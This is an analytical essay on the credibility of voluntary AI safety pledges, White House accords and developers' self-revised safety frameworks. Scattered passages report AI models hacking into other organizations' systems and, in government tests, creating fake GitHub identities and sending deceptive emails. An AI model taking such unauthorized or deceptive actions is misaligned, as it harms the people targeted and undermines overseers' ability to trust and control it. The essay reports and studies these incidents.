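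In a 2021 paper, Quek tested how the size and kind of cost affect whether people believe a threat. In December 2017, he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

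| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost, a high reducible cost and tightly tied hands all made the threat more believable than a free one. High installment costs had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and Quek thinks people may discount future costs. A low cost helped only if it was reducible. For the other three kinds, the low-cost threat scored slightly below the free one, although these differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because a determined sender would have done more. If the same holds for AI companies, a small grant for safety research may do little to make a large promise more believable.

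The first column shows a weakness in the experiment. A cost of zero is the same whether it is sunk or reducible, yet the average ratings at that level range from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap of 1.34 points can only come from wording or chance, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible ones. Comparisons within a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows. For example, the ratings of 4.91 for tied hands and 4.27 for sunk costs don't establish that tied hands work better.

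Making promises costly can also discourage people who mean them from promising. Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros, in *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, compared free and costly messages in a game where some players wanted to cooperate if their partners did and others did not want to cooperate. When messages were free, about half of the uncooperative players did not imitate the cooperative ones, apparently because they disliked making promises they would break. Players found costly messages more convincing than free ones sent in the same pattern, but they sent fewer of them. The cooperative players earned more when messages were free.

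This result suggests that some insincere senders stay silent even when lying costs nothing, which makes free pledges somewhat more believable. But I would be cautious about extending it to companies, because a player in a laboratory has to tell the lie personally, while a company's pledge may pass through lawyers and press officers who won't decide whether to keep it.

People's existing beliefs also affect how they interpret a signal, although standard models treat costliness as a property of the signal itself. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) showed that people tend to accept information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't, so the same costly act can persuade one observer and leave another unmoved. Two such observers would disagree about the likelihood ratio as well as the starting odds, and further evidence might not bring them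 together.

Reassuring others seems harder than threatening them. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Most AI pledges are closer to withdrawals, since a developer or government is promising to hold back. Quek's ratings come from threats of war, so they may overstate how much a given cost would help a promise of restraint.

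Ordinary survey participants may also differ from the officials whose job is to interpret such signals. Quek cites an earlier study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a highly elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. That result is encouraging, but the study also concerned military threats, and a regulator who can question a company's engineers has far more information than a participant reading a short description of Country X.

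### Who punishes a broken promise

Tied hands depend on an audience that objects when the sender breaks its word. Most research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then back down. A pledge not to release a dangerous model is more like a promise to stay out of a war. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015) argued that if the public values consistency, it should also punish a leader who breaks such a promise. In its survey experiment, Americans disapproved of a president who did so. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect, so it may depend on time and circumstances.

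Foreign audiences can punish a broken promise too, by not believing the next one. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults took part in a survey experiment about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Some also learned that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information lowered average belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people likely to believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell by only 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point drop in the share was not statistically significant.

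Everyone who read about a given country read about the same weapons buildup, so people believed the government less because of the broken promise, not the buildup. But learning about the broken promise had no clear effect on whether people wanted to work with either government, so a sender can evidently lose credibility without losing its partners. If AI companies are similar, regulators might doubt a developer's next safety pledge after it breaks one, while customers keep buying its products.

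The difference between China and Japan may also carry over to AI developers. People might excuse a broken promise by a developer they like but condemn the same breach by one they distrust. The most admired developers would then be freest to break their promises, even if every developer had promised the same thing.

For an audience cost to make a promise credible, the receiver also has to know that the audience exists. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this with 1,404 Americans, who played the public of a threatened country. The participants correctly perceived that a foreign leader would face an audience cost at home for backing down. They saw no difference in that cost between a democratic leader and a dictator, and found their threats equally credible. Takei and colleagues conclude that both kinds of leader can tie their hands effectively.

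People may also assume that a public promise is risky to break without asking who would punish the leader. A sender with little to fear from its audience could then gain unearned credibility. Observers of AI companies can check for this by asking who would know about a breach and what they could do about it. Rosenstock treats workers, universities and think tanks as part of the same signaling system as companies and governments. An engineer who joined a company because of its safety pledge can resign if the company drops it, and replacing that engineer costs money, while a customer who has never heard of the pledge won't leave over it.

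## Promises to governments and whether anyone can check them

An audience can punish a broken promise only if it finds out about the breach. Suppose that breaking a promise is worth *G* to a company, that a breach costs it a penalty *F* if somebody catches it, and that the chance of being caught is *p*. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping the safety tests it promised a government, but would lose $200 million in contracts if the government found out. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected loss is $20 million and the developer skips the tests. At 30%, the expected loss is $60 million and it runs them. The break-even point is 25%. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the government would need a penalty of $500 million, which is more than the contracts are worth.

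Mistaken accusations also weaken a promise. Suppose the government catches 30% of breaches but also wrongly punishes 10% of developers that did run the tests. Running the tests then lowers the chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, which is worth $40 million, so the developer skips them after all. Vague wording makes both kinds of error more likely, because nobody can be sure what counts as a breach.

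### What the companies promised in 2023

The seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 and the eight that followed in September faced no stated penalty. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The companies made eight promises:

- to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
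- to protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- to do research on risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intend to keep these promises until regulation covers substantially the same issues.

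The July signatories limited their promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model. Under the July wording, a company could have released an untested model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without breaking its promise. An observer would have had to rank the two models to know whether the promise applied.

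Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had itself published sufficient evidence of meeting it by the end of 2024, and 0 if it had not. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

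The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on the promise to secure model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. The other five together earned about eight of a possible 15 points on that promise's three indicators.

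### What a zero means

A company could score zero because it did nothing, because it acted without publishing enough about it, or because the search missed the document, so these figures are not compliance rates. Wang and colleagues point out that only the promise to report publicly required the companies to publish anything. A zero on that promise is fairly direct evidence of a breach.

A zero on weight security is much weaker evidence. A company with good defenses may keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves. Suppose that 80% of companies with good defenses, and all companies with poor ones, publish too little to earn a point. After seeing a zero, an observer should then lower the probability that a company has good defenses from 50% to about 44%. The promise also suits several signatories badly because they largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

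If publishing were harmless, companies with good practices would describe them, and observers could assume the worst about companies that stayed silent. Wang and colleagues think most companies could probably disclose more without hurting their security, finances or reputation. If they are right, the low scores partly reflect a lack of pressure to publish, which a regular scorecard might create.

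A score of 1 also has limits, because it relies on the company's own account and a yes-or-no indicator can't distinguish an excellent testing program from one that barely qualifies. Some promises are worded so loosely that a company is unlikely to report breaking them. For example, the companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams.

### Did the pledge change anything?

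Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company acted because of its promise. A developer that already red-teamed its models in 2022 could sign in 2023, carry on as before and earn full marks. Part of the search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could include work done several months before the first companies signed and a year and a half before Apple did.

The study has no comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign, and no scores from before the pledge. Earlier signatories tended to score higher, perhaps because the pledge had been in force longer for them. Apple, for example, had only five months between signing and the cutoff. The first companies to sign were mostly large developers with established safety teams and more to publish, which could also explain their higher scores.

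To measure the pledge's effect, a researcher would need to compare how conduct changed at companies that signed and at similar companies that didn't, which is difficult when nearly every large American developer signs. Wang and colleagues make a more practical recommendation, that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway. A company might exaggerate how much the promise changed its conduct, but its account of what it did would give outsiders something to check.

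### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) made a new set of promises after meeting President Trump at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that their "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" has four points. Companies should adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The staff responsible should have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should review progress.

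The accord sets no penalty for violations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. A moral obligation may matter to executives with a conscience, and a public promise puts some of a company's reputation at risk, but neither gives a careless company much to fear. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. If he is right, violations are also unlikely to be detected.

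The president wanted an agreement and signing cost little, so the signatures are weak evidence about any one company.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Both had signed in 2023, and both were among the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, so their absence does not show that they care less about safety than the six companies that signed. Its meaning depends on whether the White House asked them to sign and, if so, what they objected to.

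Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. It meets part of Floridi's test for agreements that lead toward binding law, since it assigns duties to named companies and provides for a review. But it has no timetable for a binding successor, and Duball notes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates at first, but on December 3, 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last two columns below cover what an outsider could learn about each deadline.

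| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team and its head | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it | What the auditor may examine and report |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap, and later whether the company meets its own dates | Whether the controls work |
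| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | How staff apply them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting took place, if the company discloses it | What the committee learned and decided |

The roadmap is the easiest promise to check, because the company keeps it by making an announcement. The promise to hold a board meeting is harder to enforce, even if everyone knows whether the meeting happened. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to hold it, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its promise.

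Most of these steps are easy for a large company, so meeting the December deadlines would be weak evidence of care, but missing one without a good excuse would be a bad sign. This makes the dates useful even though there is no penalty for missing them. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on the accord.

The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the most important deadline, for finishing an audit, is missing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are meant to monitor. A company could therefore choose areas where it expects no trouble.

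### How much an auditor would find

Hiring an auditor could raise the chance of detection a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the quality of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer might keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or by agreeing on a scope that excludes the main risks.

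Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from the accreditation rules she favors. Her objection still seems right, because each weakness she describes lowers the chance that a breach is discovered, and the effects multiply.

The developer described earlier would gain $50 million from a breach and lose $200 million if caught, so its promise holds only if the chance of detection is above 25%. If an audit covers half of the areas where a breach might occur, and the auditor finds 60% of the breaches in those areas, it finds 30% of all breaches. The promise would therefore hold if the auditor had to report every finding to the government. If the developer can persuade the auditor to soften or withhold two findings in three, the chance of detection falls to 10% and the promise fails, even though the auditor's technical skill hasn't changed.

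Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a board committee. An independent committee might well act on them, but its members also have a duty to the company and may prefer to fix a problem quietly. That could make the models safer without helping the public judge the company's promises.

### Other ways of finding out

So far, outsiders have often learned about problems in other ways. The accord followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before that break-in. Employees and journalists can thus raise the chance of detection even if a company has promised them no access. But a leak depends on someone being willing to take a risk, so neither the company nor a government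 that relies on leaks can be sure one will happen.

The promise to keep models from hacking is easier to check, because a breach usually has an outside victim. A company may notice that its systems have been invaded, although it may not know which developer's model was responsible. If a developer neglects to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, there may be no trace of this until someone misuses the model.

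Government testers can find things that neither victims nor readers of company documents would see. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests of two models in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to ordinary use and better evidence of how much a tester can learn with direct access to a model.

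In October, the American task force also told companies to disclose their own incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Whether this works depends on how much a company expects to lose by staying silent. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million in delays and bad publicity, and that hiding one costs $100 million if somebody discovers it. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding it costs only $10 million on average. The developer has a financial reason to report only if the chance of discovery or the cost of being caught at least doubles.

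### A testing framework that the public can't read

The accord's text is public, but it gives the government no right to inspect the models. An earlier American framework allows companies to let the government test powerful models before release, but the administration decided not to publish it. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, Trump told officials to create the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House in August, and those present agreed to it.

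Nolan pieced together some of the terms from people familiar with the process and from other reports. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps it in a secure environment, logs access in detail and apparently limits its use by the developer's own employees. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. One of Nolan's sources said the framework does not clearly define either condition. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

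Having the model for a month gives the government a much better check than a signature, because it doesn't need to rely on the developer's description. A company may also speak more frankly about a dangerous capability in private, where investors and rivals can't hear. But participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A developer could submit a model, hear that it is dangerous and release it anyway. The government might still retaliate, for example by canceling contracts, and a company that depends on those contracts would have to consider that risk.

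The public can check almost nothing. It doesn't know which models qualify, so it can't tell whether a company that didn't submit one broke its word. It also can't tell whether a submitted model did well. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

In a September 9 letter, ARI (2026) and 27 other organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government may need to withhold some details for national security, but asked it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help entrench those companies' position.

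This compromise looks reasonable. Publishing the exact test questions could help a developer train its model to pass, and criminals might learn from some results what a model can do. Publishing the definition of a covered model or a list of the companies that took part would cause neither problem, and it would let outsiders see which companies had stayed away, even if they couldn't see the results.

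### Promises that companies have little reason to break

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies made at the February 2026 summit in India, are also voluntary but cover different topics. The companies promised to use anonymized, aggregated data to improve understanding of how people use AI, and to strengthen the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings.

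Outsiders can check parts of these promises. They can see whether a company has published usage statistics, and researchers can run their own tests in Hindi or Swahili without the developer's permission. Companies also have less temptation to break these promises. A company that wants customers in India already has a commercial reason to find out whether its model works in Indian languages. If a company gains nothing by breaking a promise, it will keep it even if there is no penalty for breaking it.

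Keeping a promise to publish usage data reveals little about how a company would behave when safety is expensive. A developer might publish excellent data every year and still release a dangerous model to beat a rival. The New Delhi commitments may add more to what outsiders know about AI than the September accord does, but do less to show which developers are careful.

### What sanctions do in an AI race

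*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* models the costly case, in which a company gains by breaking its word. Two developers race over about 100 rounds. Acting safely costs a developer 1 per round and moves it forward one step. In the main example, acting unsafely costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. Each round, the two share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that acts unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

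With a 60% risk of disaster, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round to the developer choosing a row:

| | Rival acts safely | Rival acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer acts unsafely | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise with no sanction changes none of these numbers.

If the risk of disaster is 70%, a developer that acts unsafely against a safe rival gets about 46, less than the 51 it gets when both act safely. The race is now a stag hunt, and a developer should act safely only if it is about 81% sure that its rival will, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival still gets only 0.6. Whether costless promises could work therefore depends partly on the risk of disaster, and developers may disagree about that risk.

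In the model, a party that breaks a mutual commitment to act safely is punished with a loss of speed. In one version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of its safe rival, so it can no longer expect to win. The sanction works mainly by removing the gain from cheating, whereas a fine would leave the gain in place and add a cost.

A rival that imposes the sanction also slows itself down, by 0.3 in one version of the model and by 1 in the other. The model follows a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk of disaster is low, developers that openly refuse to commit and act unsafely come to dominate. At intermediate risk, the dominant developers are those that commit, keep their word and punish cheats. When the risk is high, most developers act safely without any commitment. If punishing slows the punisher by 1, some cheats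 can survive.

Sanctions from an outside institution produce similar results, although a weaker sanction leaves more unsafe behavior at intermediate risk. In the model, punishing all unsafe behavior, whether or not the developer made a promise, makes developers too cautious when the risk is low. This is the over-regulation in the paper's title. "Too cautious" here means only that the developers earn less than they could. A disaster in the model destroys the developer's own earnings and harms nobody else. If it also hurt the public, even a fairly small risk could justify more caution.

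The option to refuse is useful in this model because committed developers act safely only toward others that have committed, so a developer that refuses can expect its rival to act unsafely too. But under the September accord, the six companies owe the same duties whatever Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese developer does. A company that stays out therefore benefits from its rivals' restraint and gives up nothing.

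The model's payoffs also leave out the chance that a breach goes unnoticed, which is the main weakness of the real promises. And a real developer has no simple way to slow down a rival that cheats. The paper suggests damaging the rival's public reputation, or giving the job to an institution, probably an international one.

It also contrasts AI with vaccines. A company that wins a race to develop a vaccine can't profit from it until a regulator has seen evidence that the vaccine is safe. The winner of an AI race can usually release its product without first showing such evidence. The American testing framework doesn't change this, since a developer that ignores the government's findings can still launch its model and keep the revenue.

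## Safety frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Developers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval to launch a model, so the most specific rules on when to hold one back are in the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Publishing a framework ties the developer's hands, because staff, customers and officials can compare its conduct with its own rules, but the developer can also change those rules.

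In the earlier example, a developer that stood to gain $50 million from a breach kept its promise when the expected loss was $60 million. Suppose the promise is a rule in the developer's own framework against releasing a model, and rewriting the rule first would cost it $20 million in criticism and resignations. It would rewrite the rule, release the model and come out $30 million ahead. The framework deters only releases that would gain the developer less than $20 million, however severe the penalty for a breach. If there is only a 50% chance that anybody notices the revision, the limit falls to $10 million.

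### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

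*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists 12 developers that had published a framework by September 2026, all of them among the 20 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and Naver and Magic followed within six weeks of it. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published their first versions between February 3 and February 17, 2025, around the deadline. Seven companies would be unlikely to publish similar documents in the same two weeks without the pledge, so signing it probably changed what they did.

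The other eight signatories broke a promise that anyone could check. The pledge has no penalty for this, but one consequence is bad publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers told Mistral and Z.ai, both Seoul signatories, to publish full frameworks, and Mistral received the lowest grade of the nine companies.

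Under the Seoul promise, withholding a model is harder than publishing a framework, and each company sets its own threshold for withholding one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

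These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, and the standard is demanding for a young industry, but some of the gaps bear directly on credibility. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often using words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise, so making it puts little of the company's reputation at risk.

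### How developers change their rules

Seven of the 12 developers have published at least two numbered versions of their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and checked 710 commitment instances for changes. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who carried it out, how firmly the developer promised it (such as by replacing "will" with "may"), what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Renumbering a paragraph did not count as material.

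Zhu then read what each developer had published about the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and checked whether a reader of that account alone would learn of the change. For 64% of material changes (252 of 392), the account did not clearly identify what had changed and in which direction. That figure includes changes that the account only hinted at by naming the general area. For 30% of material changes, the account didn't point to the change at all.

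| Revision | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them | Not clearly identified (strict) | Not identified at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
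| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 65% | No account published | No account published |

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, almost half of them in Meta's version 2 and Anthropic's version 3.0. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%. Neither percentage accounts for how much each commitment matters, and a new promise to publish a report does not make up for the loss of a promise to stop training.

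Developers were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, their accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely rather than omit them more often. For instance, when Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, it wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it would do so.

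Stelling and colleagues had already compared versions of the frameworks at xAI and Google DeepMind and concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. One change concerns the point at which DeepMind would consider a model dangerously good at speeding up AI research. In version 2.0, this meant progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 kept "substantially" but left out the number and the dates, while DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Outsiders can no longer argue about whether progress has doubled, so the decision about what counts as substantial is left almost entirely to DeepMind.

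DeepMind also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" in the same revision, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a bad decision. In August 2025, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026, it replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk. The limit was loose, since a model could be dishonest almost half the time and still pass, but anyone with the test results could check whether a model met it.

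Some changes do not come with a new version number, so readers can easily miss them. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a different text but kept the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

Longer explanations did not make revisions much clearer. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0 but did not clearly identify 67% of the changes. DeepMind explained its version 3.1 in 358 words, with six listed items, and did not clearly identify 48% of the changes, the lowest share of all. A marked-up copy showing every edit works better still. The one Anthropic published for its own version 3.1 showed all five material changes, including two that its written summaries did not clearly identify. Zhu recommends that developers list every material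 change and its direction, which the new laws in California and the European Union don't require.

### How far to trust these percentages

A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, and Claude models also checked it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the revisions, and these supply 165 of the 392 changes with an account. Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements.

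The coders mostly agreed about whether a change was material and which way it went, but agreed less about whether the developer had announced it. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. The strict rate and the tendency to weaken commitments therefore seem fairly reliable, but the lenient rate depends heavily on judgment.

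Eight revisions are also too few to show what kind of account works best. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety standards in other industries, so corporate policies of all kinds may change this way. Zhu does not infer motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply be more interested in what they added.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework and a model for others. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", using temporary measures that the chief executive could approve. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of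 the revision. Other passages still promised a pause, for instance if a model in training became too capable for the security in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, went much further.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Delay promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its leading rivals have strong safeguards |
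| Protection of model weights against states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A published roadmap of specific but nonbinding goals |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report required | A report every three to six months |

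In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says it aspires to the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

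Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. American politics had also turned toward competitiveness and growth, and the research organization RAND had said that meeting the strictest security standard was "currently not possible".

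In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. It gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause. Any penalty that depends on the developer's own finding has this problem, and a heavier penalty makes it more tempting to read an ambiguous test as a pass.

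In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including a commitment not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. People who never believed in a company's commitments can therefore end up helping to decide whether it keeps them.

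Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but became more positive. They point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

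This seems right but incomplete. Removing the old promise should only slightly change the forecast of an observer who already gave it little weight. Anthropic can also hold a model back without a promise, and in November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to one (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But many people had taken the promised pause for a firm commitment, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic probably got more credit than the promise's wording justified for more than two years.

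The new commitments have some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap and grades its own progress. It must seek outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so critics may have no time to object beforehand.

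### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate.

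Other developers have similar clauses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September 2025, DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip. If each release only has to be about as safe as a rival's last one, small declines in safety can accumulate.

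A developer can set conditions like these in good faith. If the race is a stag hunt, even a careful developer has reason to make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint, though the details of the condition matter a great deal.

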